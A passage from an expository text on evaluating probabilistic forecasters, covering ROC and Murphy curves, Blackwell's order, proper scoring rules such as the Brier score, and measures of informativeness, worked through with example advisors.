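Many fields judge forecasts with a ROC curve instead. For each possible cut-off, it plots the hit rate (the share of events with a forecast at or above the cut-off) against the false alarm rate (the share of non-events with such a forecast). The fine advisor has a hit rate of 45% and a false alarm rate of 5% at a cut-off of 90%, and a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 55% at a cut-off of 50%. The coarse advisor has only one useful cut-off, with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 30%. This point lies on the line joining the fine advisor's two points. The fine advisor's curve is higher everywhere else except at the two ends,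 where the curves meet.

Blackwell noted in 1953 that for two states the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) prove in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that the ROC curves of two calibrated forecasts cross exactly as often as their Murphy curves do. A Murphy curve shows the average loss at each threshold. For a calibrated advisor, it is the integrated distribution curve turned upside down, apart from a scale factor and a term that all advisors share.

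With real forecasts, the curves can give a clear ranking or nearly one. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four agencies' day-ahead solar flare forecasts from 2016 and 2017. The American agency had lower losses than the Korean agency at every threshold, so every user should prefer it. It also had lower losses than the Belgian observatory at nearly every threshold, but that is not quite enough to conclude that every user should prefer it. The Belgian forecasts also tended to be too high, so recalibration could have removed part of their disadvantage.

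A ROC curve depends only on how the forecast values are ranked, so miscalibration can mislead anyone who reads dominance off the plot. A raw curve may dip below a straight line joining two of its points. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) explains that recalibration fills in these dips, and that one forecast may then dominate another even though their raw curves cross. Blackwell's order matches the comparison between the filled-in curves.

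The order also helps to separate calibration from knowledge in people. In the cell-classification experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices practised with an AI's predictions and then worked alone. Those who saw the AI's rather cautious probabilities, deliberately left unaltered, became better calibrated. They might have learned which cells were hard to judge, or they might have toned down all their answers. To tell these apart, the researchers recalibrated each person's judgements from before and after practice and compared the two sets in the Blackwell order. Recalibration undoes a uniform toning-down, so the two sets would be equally informative if nothing else had changed. The simpler measures favoured the toning-down explanation, since neither accuracy nor resolution improved credibly more in this group than in the others.

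### Pairs that the order leaves unranked

The specialist's curve crosses the coarse advisor's at t = 0.375 and, by symmetry, at t = 0.625. At low thresholds the specialist's curve is 0.1t, and from t = 0.3 the coarse advisor's is 0.5(t − 0.3). Setting these equal gives the first crossing. The fine advisor's curve is 0.25(t − 0.1) from t = 0.1 to 0.5, and it meets the specialist's at t = 1/6 and again at t = 5/6.

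| Pair | Thresholds where the first is better | Thresholds where the second is better |
|---|---|---|
| Fine and coarse | 0.1 to 0.9, except 0.5 | none |
| Coarse and specialist | 0.375 to 0.625 | below 0.375 or above 0.625 |
| Fine and specialist | 1/6 to 5/6 | below 1/6 or above 5/6 |

A doctor has a threshold of 1/6 if a correct treatment does five times as much good as a needless one does harm. The doctor should prefer the specialist if this ratio is above five, and the fine advisor if it is between one and five. Neither advisor is a garbling of the other, because adding noise cannot turn the fine advisor's forecasts into certainties, and someone who hears only the specialist's 50% cannot identify the cases that deserve 10%.

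DeGroot called this an unavoidable drawback of so strong a method of comparison. One user with an unusual threshold is enough to prevent two advisors from being ranked. Advisors often know different things, and then some users will usually do better with one advisor and some with the other.

A single summary figure is generally not enough to establish that one advisor is more refined than another. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) proves that one calibrated forecast dominates another exactly when its forecasts give the higher average for every convex function, and that it must then have the higher variance. The result covers calibrated forecasts of any average quantity, such as demand for a product, as well as probabilities. A more refined advisor therefore always has at least as much resolution, but an advisor with more resolution need not be more refined. Ehrendorfer similarly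 found that, for simple weather forecasting systems, mean squared error alone generally can't establish that one system dominates another unless the better system's accuracy is above a fairly high critical value.

Summary figures can rank the same advisors differently, as they do for the coarse advisor and the specialist. The specialist has the higher resolution, but the coarse advisor has the higher AUROC, at 0.70 against 0.68. The fine advisor, with an AUROC of 0.80, necessarily beats the coarse one on both figures.

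The same problem arises in comparing income inequality, where economists use the Lorenz curve to show what share of all income goes to the poorest tenth, quarter or half of a population. DeGroot drew the same curve for forecasters, with cases in place of people and events in place of income. The quarter of cases with the lowest forecasts contains 5% of all events for the fine advisor and 15% for the coarse one. The more refined advisor is the one whose Lorenz curve is never above the other's, and crossing curves again mean no ranking. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) recovers part of a ranking when the curves cross only once, by considering only some of the possible ways to score forecasts. The specialist's curve crosses each of the other two twice.

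Choosing at random between two unranked advisors is no more informative than consulting either one alone. If a user tosses a coin each day to decide whether to ask the coarse advisor or the specialist, the forecasts are calibrated, but their curve lies halfway between the two advisors' curves. DeGroot and Fienberg show that such a mixture beats one advisor only if the other already does. Averaging two advisors' forecasts can even make them miscalibrated. For example, the average of the perfect advisor and the constant one is 75% whenever the event is about to happen and 25% whenever it is not.

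*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* notes, however, that for yes-or-no events, any two advisors have a least informative advisor that dominates both. At each threshold, its curve equals the higher of their two curves. For the coarse advisor and the specialist, it would forecast 0% in a tenth of cases, 37.5% in four tenths, 62.5% in four tenths and 100% in a tenth. Someone who hears both advisors and knows how their forecasts are related does at least as well as someone who hears only this one.

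### Three or more outcomes

With more than two outcomes, calibration is more demanding. DeGroot and Fienberg point out that a forecaster who is calibrated for rain against no rain may not be calibrated when the forecast must distinguish kinds of rain. The curve test also fails, and a ranking that holds for every yes-or-no question may not hold for every user.

Bertschinger and Rauh give an example that can be pictured as a walk. Each day, an avalanche will strike exactly one of three equally likely valleys, and a walker must cross one of them. Two calibrated advisors forecast where it will strike. An all-or-nothing advisor correctly names the valley that will be hit on half of all days and gives each valley a one-in-three chance on the rest. An eliminating advisor names one safe valley every day and gives each of the other two a 50% chance of being hit.

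For predicting whether the avalanche will strike a particular valley, the all-or-nothing advisor's curve is never below the eliminating advisor's. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, the values are 0.25 and 0.17. The all-or-nothing advisor is at least as good for any choice between two actions. But the walker has three actions, and can do better with the eliminating advisor. Suppose a safe crossing is worth 1 and meeting the avalanche is worth −5. With the eliminating advisor, the walker is always safe and gets 1. With the all-or-nothing advisor, the walker gets 1 on informed days and 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 5 = −1 on the others, for an average of 0.

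DeGroot and Fienberg looked for conditions on yes-or-no groupings that would guarantee refinement for all the outcomes together, but could not find any. The avalanche example shows why. The all-or-nothing advisor is at least as refined on every yes-or-no question about the valleys, yet it isn't more refined overall. An evaluator who checks each outcome separately could therefore choose the wrong advisor for the walker. Refinement can still be tested mechanically, because finding a suitable noise matrix, or showing that none exists, is a standard linear programming problem.

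Rankings also become more fragile with three or more states. Blackwell considered a test with two results for a condition with three states, in which the chance of a positive result is 0%, 50% and 100% respectively. This test does not dominate one whose chances are 49%, 50% and 52%, even though the second test is hardly more than noise. Any garbling of the first test's results gives the middle state a chance halfway between the other two, and 50% is not halfway between 49% and 52%. Bertschinger and Rauh add that, with three or more states, two experiments may have no least informative experiment that dominates both.

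### Matching an advisor's record and matching its forecasts

A garbling reproduces another advisor's statistics but not its individual forecasts. The assistant's messages have the same record as the coarse advisor's, but the assistant may report 30% on a day when the coarse advisor forecasts 70%. This distinction later caused some confusion.

In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) extended DeGroot and Fienberg's theory to any finite number of outcomes. His condition for calibrated advisors is that the first advisor's forecasts average y over the cases in which the second forecasts y. He proved that the first advisor then has at least as much resolution as the second under a broad class of scores, not only the usual one. He also presented this condition as equivalent to DeGroot and Fienberg's. But his argument assumes that the noise is the actual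 relation between the two advisors' forecasts, whereas their definition allows any noise that reproduces the second advisor's record.

The difference matters if the fine and coarse advisors make their errors independently, given the outcome. The fine advisor's forecasts then average 66% when the event happens and 34% when it does not. Among the cases that the coarse advisor puts at 70%, the fine advisor's forecasts average 0.7 × 66% + 0.3 × 34%, or about 56%. Bröcker's condition requires an average of 70%, so it fails even though the fine advisor is at least as good for every user.

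Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, used an example of this kind to correct a theorem that Schervish published in 1989. In his example, two measurements are independent given the outcome, and one leads to smaller losses at every threshold, but the condition doesn't hold between them. Tasche reconciled the results using a theorem of Strassen's. If one advisor's curve is nowhere lower than the other's, the condition holds for some pair of advisors with the same two records, but not necessarily for the actual pair. The curve test and the condition agree when one advisor has all the information the other has.

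A user who can have only one advisor can therefore use the curve test to choose between the two. Separate records of their forecasts can't show whether the second advisor would add anything to the first. DeGroot and Fienberg showed that the second advisor is redundant only if the event happens as often as the first advisor's forecast implies, whatever the second one forecasts.

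## Scores that put every advisor on one scale

Blackwell's order can't rank the specialist against the coarse advisor, but anyone drawing up a league table has to rank them. Scoring rules make this possible by comparing each forecast with what happened and averaging the results. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Lower scores are better, and the score is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

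### The parts of a Brier score

Take all the cases that got a particular forecast p, and let r be the share of them in which the event happened. The squared error is (1 − p)² in those cases and p² in the others, so the group's average is

r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = (p − r)² + r(1 − r).

The term (p − r)² is the penalty for giving the group the wrong probability, and it is zero if the advisor is calibrated. The term r(1 − r) remains even when the probability is right, because the group still contains both events and non-events. It is largest when r is 50% and zero when r is 0% or 100%.

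The score for the whole record is the average over all the groups. Their rates average to the base rate b, and resolution is the variance of those rates, so the average of r² is b² plus resolution. That makes the average of r(1 − r) equal to b(1 − b) minus resolution, and therefore

Brier score = squared calibration error − resolution + b(1 − b).

Squared calibration error is the average of (p − r)². It differs from expected calibration error only in squaring each gap, so when one is zero the other is too. The last term, base-rate uncertainty, is the same for all advisors who forecast the same cases. Allan Murphy published this decomposition in 1973.

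For calibrated advisors the first term is zero, so ranking them by Brier score is the same as ranking them by resolution. With a base rate of 50%, the constant advisor scores 0.25, the coarse advisor 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21, the fine advisor 0.17 and the specialist 0.20. An advisor that gave 10% or 90% at random would score 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, much worse than the constant advisor.

Real economic forecasts can have equal calibration but unequal resolution. Dimitriadis and colleagues examined a long-running survey in which professional forecasters estimate how likely US output is to shrink in coming quarters. They compared the panel's average forecast with that of one of its most regular members over 61 quarters. For forecasts two quarters ahead, both had a squared calibration error of 0.043, but the panel's resolution was 0.075 and the member's was 0.013. The panel's Brier score was 0.144 and the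 member's was 0.207. Someone who gave the base rate every quarter would have scored 0.177, better than the member.

Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare because base-rate uncertainty varies. A score of 0.09 would beat all four example advisors when the base rate is 50%, but if the event happens only 10% of the time, the constant advisor also gets 0.09. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, avoids this problem by subtracting each agent's Brier score from the market price's Brier score on the same questions. The base-rate term cancels, leaving the agent's advantage over the market in resolution plus its advantage in calibration.

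### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper because someone who believes p and reports x expects a score of (x − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and so best, only at x = p.

Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. One example is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and reports x expects a difference of 0.7(1 − x) + 0.3x = 0.7 − 0.4x. This falls as x rises, so they do best by reporting 100%.

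Two other strictly proper scores will matter below. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The spherical score divides that probability by √(x² + (1 − x)²) and subtracts the result from 1.

Murphy's decomposition works for all of them. Write H(p) for the average score of someone who reports p in cases where the event happens at rate p. For the Brier score, H(p) = p(1 − p). Reporting p when the true rate is r adds an average penalty D(r, p), which cannot be negative if the score is proper. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that a record's score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part under every proper rule. In the three-term form,

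mean score = average of D(r, p) − [H(b) − average of H(r)] + H(b).

The bracketed term is a generalised form of resolution. For the logarithmic score with base-2 logarithms, it measures, in bits, how much the forecasts reveal about the outcome. The coarse advisor provides 0.12 bits per case, the specialist 0.20 and the fine advisor 0.27. The perfect advisor provides 1 bit, the maximum for an event with a 50% probability.

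For a calibrated advisor, the mean score is the average of H over its forecasts. H is always concave and is the upside-down version of the value function V, which described what a user could earn from a forecast. Foster and Hart explain that any decision problem therefore generates a proper score, in which the forecaster's score is the user's loss from taking the best action for the forecast. The score is strictly proper only if every change in the forecast could affect some decision the score covers. The concert organiser's score would not be strictly proper, since forecasts of 40% and 50% both lead to hiring the tent.

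### Why calibration alone rewards hedging

Over any limited number of forecasts, scoring advisors on calibration error alone encourages them to hedge by replacing what they know about a case with the more predictable frequency in some wider class of cases. For this reason, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld objected in 1985 that such a score is improper.

Suppose the fine advisor faces 40 independent cases and believes that 10 of them have a 10% chance, 20 have a 50% chance and 10 have a 90% chance. Even if all these beliefs are right, each group's outcome rate will usually differ from the forecast by chance, giving an expected squared calibration error of about 0.011. If the advisor instead says 50% in all 40 cases, the error depends only on the overall outcome rate, which varies less. Hedging this way cuts the expected error by more than half, to about 0.004, even though the forecasts no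 longer distinguish between the cases. The Brier score would penalize the hedging, rising from an expected 0.17 to 0.25.

A forecaster who sees the results along the way can go further and improve his calibration by announcing a probability he doesn't believe. Suppose he has given nine days a 70% chance of rain and it has rained on seven of them. The tenth day looks dry, and he privately puts the chance of rain at 5%. If he announces 70% and the day is dry, it will have rained on seven of the ten days he gave 70%, which is perfect calibration. His expected squared calibration error is about 0.0005 if he says 70% and 0.010 if he says 5%.

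The gain from hedging shrinks as the record grows, because luck averages out. But measuring calibration alone still doesn't reward the fine advisor for being informative, since its honest forecasts and a constant 50% then both have an error of zero. The Brier score's calibration term can also reward hedging, but the score as a whole is proper because a forecaster who hedges loses more in resolution than he can expect to gain in calibration.

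### Scores as sums over thresholds

Proper scores look like arbitrary formulas, but each of them is a way of adding up the losses of users with different decision thresholds. Suppose a user acts when the forecast exceeds t. Compared with someone who knew the outcome in advance, this user loses

- t, if the forecast is above t and the event does not happen
- 1 − t, if the forecast is t or below and the event happens
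- nothing otherwise.

The statistician Mark Schervish showed in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of these losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), Flores, Schiff and colleagues trace the formula to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill, and credit Schervish with recognising that it sums over decisions with different penalties for error.

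The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight. If the event does not happen after a forecast of p, every user with a threshold t below p has wrongly acted and loses t. Adding up these losses from t = 0 to t = p gives p²/2. If the event does happen, every user with a threshold between p and 1 has wrongly failed to act and loses 1 − t, and these losses add up to (1 − p)²/2. Doubling the two totals gives the squared errors, p² and (1 − p)².

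Other scores weight the thresholds differently. The logarithmic score weights threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%, and the weight grows without limit towards 0% and 100%. The spherical score's weight peaks at 50%, where it is about 2.8 times the weight near 0% or 100%. Accuracy, the share of cases in which the forecast is on the right side of 50%, puts all its weight on the 50% threshold.

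Since the weights are never negative, an advisor whose losses are no higher than another's at every threshold does at least as well on every proper score. This is true of a more refined advisor, so it never scores worse than a less refined one, though the two may tie on a score that gives some thresholds no weight. Foster and Hart prove this another way, by showing that splitting an advisor's groups more finely and relabelling them never worsens any proper score. If two advisors' curves cross, each is better at some thresholds, and which one gets the better score depends on the weights.

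### Murphy diagrams

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, proposed comparing forecasters at all thresholds at once with a Murphy diagram, which plots the Murphy curves described earlier. Dimitriadis and colleagues use a version with doubled losses, in which the area under the curve is the Brier score and the height at 50% is the share of wrong calls at a 50% cutoff. The table gives this doubled loss for the example advisors.

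| Advisor | t = 0.1 | t = 0.3 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.7 | t = 0.9 | Area (Brier score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Coarse | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Fine | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Specialist | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The constant advisor's curve is a triangle with its peak at 50%, because users with that threshold have the most to gain from information. The coarse advisor's curve is the same triangle, except that it is flat at 0.30 between thresholds of 30% and 70%. The specialist's curve is a fifth lower than the constant advisor's at every threshold.

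These shapes explain why the specialist gets the better Brier score. The curves cross at 37.5% and 62.5%. The area between them is 0.0125 in the middle stretch, where the coarse advisor is better, and 0.0225 in the rest, where the specialist is better, so the specialist wins by 0.01. A score that gave the middle stretch more than 1.8 times (0.0225/0.0125) the weight of the rest would rank the coarse advisor first.

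Dimitriadis and colleagues found a similar conflict in their solar flare data between the Korean agency's forecasts and those of a system from Trinity College Dublin. The Dublin system had lower losses at thresholds up to about 30%, and the Korean agency did better above 50%. The Korean agency had a slightly better Brier score, 0.184 to 0.193, but came last on the logarithmic score with an infinite penalty. A forecaster receives that penalty whenever it gives zero probability to something that then happens.

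Part of the conflict here came from miscalibration. The Dublin forecasts had higher resolution (0.052 against 0.035) but also a larger squared calibration error (0.034 against 0.007). If both systems had been recalibrated on the same record, Dublin would have had the better Brier score. The Murphy diagram shows only the total loss at each threshold, so Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend printing it next to a calibration chart and a ROC curve, which show miscalibration and low resolution separately.

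### Four measures, three rankings

The usual measures give conflicting accounts of the four example advisors.

| Advisor | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC | Accuracy at a 50% cut | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Coarse | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Fine | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Specialist | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0 |

Expected calibration error can't distinguish between any of the advisors. Accuracy gives the coarse advisor the same score as the fine one, because moving a forecast from 70% to 90% doesn't change which side of 50% it is on. If a forecast of exactly 50% counts as half right, the coarse advisor is also much more accurate than the specialist. AUROC also ranks the coarse advisor above the specialist, but the Brier score ranks the specialist higher.

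Accuracy ranks the coarse advisor higher because it uses a 50% threshold, where the specialist compares worst. AUROC gives the same ranking for a less obvious reason. David Hand showed in 2009 that a calibrated forecaster's AUROC is also an average of losses over thresholds, but that the thresholds come from the forecaster's own predictions. With a base rate of 50%, AUROC is 1 minus the height of the advisor's Murphy curve, averaged over the advisor's own forecasts. The coarse advisor is scored at thresholds of 30% and 70%, where its curve stands at 0.30, so its AUROC is 0.70. The specialist is scored at a threshold of 50% in eight tenths of cases, where its curve stands at 0.40, and loses nothing at its forecasts of 0% and 100%, so its AUROC is 1 − 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.68. If both were scored at the coarse advisor's thresholds, the specialist would rank higher, with an average loss of 0.24 against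 0.30.

Hand called this dependence on the forecaster absurd, since how harmful a false alarm is doesn't depend on which forecaster raised it. AUROC is more suitable when the user can act on only a fixed number of cases. Flores and colleagues give the example of a hospital allocating intensive care beds, where how patients rank matters more than whether each one passes a threshold. They recommend AUROC if the number of beds is uncertain, but the Brier or logarithmic score for separate decisions with uncertain thresholds.

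Two strictly proper scores can also rank the same calibrated advisors differently. Foster and Hart give an example with two perfectly calibrated forecasters and a base rate of 50%. One forecasts 20% in half of all cases and 80% in the other half. The other forecasts 50% in six cases out of ten, 0% in two and 100% in two.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Spherical score | Error rate at a 50% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
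| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 0.1754 | 0.20 |
| 0%, 50% or 100% | 0.15 | 0.1757 | 0.30 |

Foster and Hart's quadratic scores are 0.32 and 0.30 because they count the squared error twice, once for the event and once for the non-event. The forecaster with 20% and 80% has lower losses at thresholds between one third and two thirds, and the other has lower losses outside that range. The spherical score puts just enough extra weight on the middle to reverse the Brier score's ranking and put the forecaster with 20% and 80% ahead. Foster and Hart add that the spherical score belongs to a family of scores, and that scores further along in the family rank that forecaster ahead by a wider margin, approaching the error rates in the last column.

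The example also shows that comparisons of information depend more on the choice of score than checks of calibration do. Foster and Hart prove that if a forecaster's calibration error goes to zero under the Brier score, it goes to zero under every bounded proper score. An evaluator can therefore check calibration with whichever of these scores is convenient. But a forecaster with better resolution than another under the Brier score may not have better resolution under a different bounded proper score, even if both forecasters are perfectly calibrated.

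### One default score or the whole curve

A default score is useful in practice because contests and leaderboards need a single number, and the people who run them often don't know who will use the forecasts. If there has to be a default, the Brier score is a good candidate. It is always finite and strictly proper, and its assumption that every threshold matters equally is at least easy to state. It would also improve on accuracy, which is widely used but implies an extreme weighting of the thresholds. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, while the Brier and logarithmic scores were rare.

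Equal weights are still a strong assumption in many fields. Assel and colleagues argued in 2017 that the Brier score is unsuitable for clinical decisions because it counts thresholds that no doctor would consider. Someone deciding whether to order a biopsy may have a threshold of 5%, 10% or 20%, but is unlikely to have one of 80%. Flores and colleagues agree and restrict the average to a plausible range of thresholds, which gives a bounded version of the Brier score.

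The restriction can change the ranking even when the ordinary scores are far apart. For thresholds between 5% and 20%, the specialist's advice is worth an average of 0.0125 per case to the users of the earlier threshold table, compared with 0.0083 for the fine advisor's and nothing for the coarse advisor's. The specialist ranks first, although the fine advisor has a much better Brier score over the full range. A drawback of the bounded score is that it is proper but no longer strictly proper, because a forecaster gains nothing by distinguishing a 1% chance from a 4% chance if no threshold lies between them.

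The logarithmic score is a more contentious default because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. The economist Reinhard Selten rejected the implication that this is "an unforgivable sin" even when the event was extremely improbable. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared 17 sets of forecasts for stronger solar flares, which occurred on 3.5% of days. The set with the best Brier score contained only forecasts of 0% and 100%. It had lower losses than its rivals at most thresholds, yet its logarithmic score was infinite. A user who would stake everything on a forecast of 0% has good reason to avoid a forecaster who issues it wrongly, but most users take no such risk, and for them the infinite penalty obscures how useful the advice is.

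Plotting the whole curve avoids choosing weights on the users' behalf. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) does this for day-ahead thunderstorm forecasts and marks the decision thresholds of 9.5% and 29.5%, so readers can compare the systems at those points. But the curves become unreadable with dozens of forecasters, so Dimitriadis and colleagues plot each forecaster as a single point, with calibration error on one axis and resolution on the other, and draw Murphy curves only for the few that look interesting.

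A single score leaves out more for some pairs of advisors than for others. The fine advisor's lead over the coarse one, 0.17 to 0.21, has the same direction under every strictly proper score, so a league table loses little by reporting it as a number. The specialist's lead over the coarse advisor is only 0.01 and depends on the weights. A lead that small is also hard to establish from a real record. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that, in the setting of *Foresight Arena*, detecting a true advantage of 0.02 over the market price takes about 350 resolved questions, and detecting one of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many. For pairs this close, a user with a known threshold learns more from the Murphy curves than from the advisors' order in the table.

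## When neither advisor is better for everyone

The coarse advisor is better for users whose thresholds lie between 37.5% and 62.5%, and the specialist is better for everyone else. The Blackwell order therefore does not help someone who must choose one advisor for others, such as a company buying a single forecasting model for all its branches. The simplest remedy is to learn more about the users.

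### Narrowing the range of users

If the chooser knows that every threshold lies within a certain range, only that part of the curves matters. One advisor is better throughout the range if its curve is higher at both ends and at each of its own forecasts in between. Its curve is straight between those points, and the other advisor's curve is convex, so the other curve stays below it. The coarse advisor makes no forecasts between 40% and 60%, so for that range we only need to compare the curves at the two ends. The coarse advisor's curve is at 0.05 and the specialist's is at 0.04 when the threshold is 40%, and they are at 0.15 and 0.14 when it is 60%, so every user in the range does better with the coarse advisor.

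A user with more than two actions has several thresholds, and the better advisor may differ between them. The concert organiser's thresholds are 1/3 and 0.6. The specialist is worth $150 more per concert than the coarse advisor at the first threshold and $50 less at the second, so it is worth $100 more overall.

This method depends on how well the chooser knows the users' thresholds. A chooser who assumes thresholds between 40% and 60% will pick the coarse advisor, which is no use to a user whose threshold is 20%.

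### Leaving out some kinds of decision

Lehmann (1988), in *Comparing Location Experiments*, argued that requiring one source to be better for all decisions is too strict. He proposed considering only monotone decisions, in which both the states and the actions have a natural order and higher actions become more worthwhile in higher states. Choosing a drug dose is often monotone, because a strong dose becomes more worthwhile as the disease gets worse.

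*On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (Cheng and Kim, 2024) describes Lehmann's order in terms of noise. The order applies when higher signals are better evidence of higher states. A Blackwell garbling must add the same noise in every state, but Lehmann's order also allows noise that depends on the state, as long as that noise is more likely to produce high signals in low states. Such noise can only weaken the link between high signals and high states.

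It resolves a puzzle from the section on Blackwell's theorem, where a test with a 0%, 50% or 100% chance of a positive result in three states failed to dominate one with chances of 49%, 50% and 52%. Suppose the states are no disease, mild disease and severe disease. We can reproduce the second test's chances exactly by keeping the first test's positive results 52% of the time and turning its negative results into positives 48% of the time, or 49% if the patient is healthy. The added noise depends on the state only because healthy patients get slightly more false alarms, so the first test is at least as good for every monotone decision.

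For yes-or-no events, however, Lehmann's restriction excludes no decisions, because every decision is monotone. With only two outcomes, we can always order the actions by how much better they do if the event happens than if it does not. For the concert organiser, the order is open air, tent, indoors. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance with Only Two States of the World*, proves formally that monotone decisions are enough in this case. Blackwell showed in 1953 that limiting the number of actions makes no difference when there are two states.

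### Many signals for each case

Blackwell asked in 1951 whether several independent signals of one kind could be better for everyone than the same number of another kind, even if neither kind was better for everyone as a single signal. This can happen, as it does with the specialist and the coarse advisor.

Suppose that each case comes with either n signals of the specialist's kind or n of the coarse advisor's kind, and that the signals are independent given the outcome. Each specialist signal has a 20% chance of settling the case, so the chance that n of them leave the probability at 50% is 0.8ⁿ. The specialist's curve is linear for thresholds up to 50% and symmetrical beyond, so comparing the two kinds at a threshold of 50% is enough. The better kind there is the one that allows more correct calls. With coarse signals, the best call is the one that the majority of the signals favor.

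| Signals per case | Right calls, specialist | Right calls, coarse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 68.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 74.4% | 78.4% |
| 4 | 79.5% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 83.6% | 83.7% |
| 6 | 86.9% | 83.7% |

With four signals, the specialist's kind is better for every user. With five, it narrowly fails to be better for everyone, because a fifth coarse signal, unlike a fourth, can break a tie. With six or more, it is again better for every user. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019) mention a similar pair in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, where one source dominates with two signals but not with three.

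Their main result is a test for dominance in large samples. It uses the Rényi divergences, a family of measures of how differently signals behave when the event happens and when it does not. For each number α above 0 other than 1,

R(α) = 1/(α − 1) × log Σ P(s | event)^α × P(s | no event)^(1 − α),

where the sum runs over all signals s. (The value at α = 1 is a limit.) One source beats another in all large enough samples if and only if its divergence is higher for every α, both as written and with the event and non-event swapped. Half of the proof is short. The divergence of n independent signals is n times that of one, so taking more signals never changes which source has the higher divergence. A source that dominates in large samples must therefore already have the higher divergences for a single signal. The converse is much harder to prove.

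The theorem assumes that the two sources differ in the strongest evidence they can give for and against the event, and that no signal settles the question for certain. It therefore doesn't cover the specialist, although a direct calculation gives the result one would expect from the theorem. More signals do not always produce a ranking. The fine advisor and the specialist remain unranked however many signals of each kind a user has, because the fine signals always allow more correct calls at a 50% threshold, while the specialist's are always better at thresholds close to 0% or 100%.

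This approach works for choosing between medical tests or sensors that can take many separate readings, but seldom for choosing between advisors. Asking the same advisor ten times whether it will rain tomorrow doesn't produce ten independent signals, because all the answers draw on the same knowledge.

### The largest advantage on each side

Even when the users are unknown and each case gets only one forecast, a chooser can work out how much is at stake. In *Measuring Informativeness Gap of (Mis)Calibrated Predictors*, Feng and Tang (2025) define the informativeness gap of advisor A over advisor B as the most that any one user's expected payoff could rise by using A instead of B. The definition covers only users whose payoff from any given action changes by at most 1 depending on whether the event happens. Without this limit, multiplying a user's payoffs by 1,000 would multiply the gap too.

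For two calibrated advisors, the gap is twice the largest vertical distance by which A's integrated distribution curve rises above B's:

gap of A over B = 2 × max over t of [C_A(t) − C_B(t)].

The factor of 2 comes from users who must bet one way or the other. Suppose that betting on the event pays y − t and betting against it pays t − y, where y is again the outcome, 1 or 0. Each bet's payoff changes by 1 with the outcome, which is the most the limit allows. With a forecast of p, the better bet has an expected payoff of

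|p − t| = 2(t − p)⁺ + (p − t).

The last term averages to the base rate minus t for both advisors, so the difference between them is twice the difference between their curves. No other decision can produce a larger difference, because any decision splits into thresholds, and under the limit the slope of the value function can rise by only 2 in total, from −1 to 1. The difference is largest when the whole rise occurs at the threshold where the curves are furthest apart.

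The coarse advisor's curve is furthest above the specialist's at 50%, where the values are 0.10 and 0.05. The coarse advisor's gap over the specialist is twice that difference, or 0.10. The specialist's largest lead is 0.03, at both 30% and 70%, so its gap over the coarse advisor is 0.06.

A quiz illustrates these numbers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, a player who relies on the coarse advisor averages 0.70 and one who relies on the specialist averages 0.60, which gives the gap of 0.10. If players may also pass for 0.7 points, the specialist's user passes on the 50% forecasts and averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76. The coarse advisor's user still averages 0.70, which gives the gap of 0.06 in the specialist's favor.

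| Gap of this advisor | over constant | over coarse | over fine | over specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Fine | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Specialist | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 |

A gap of zero means that the other advisor is at least as good for everyone, so the table contains the whole Blackwell order. It also distinguishes pairs that are nearly ranked from pairs where either choice can leave some users much worse off. For example, the order doesn't rank the fine advisor against the specialist, but a user who chooses the fine advisor loses at most 0.02, while one who chooses the specialist can lose 0.10.

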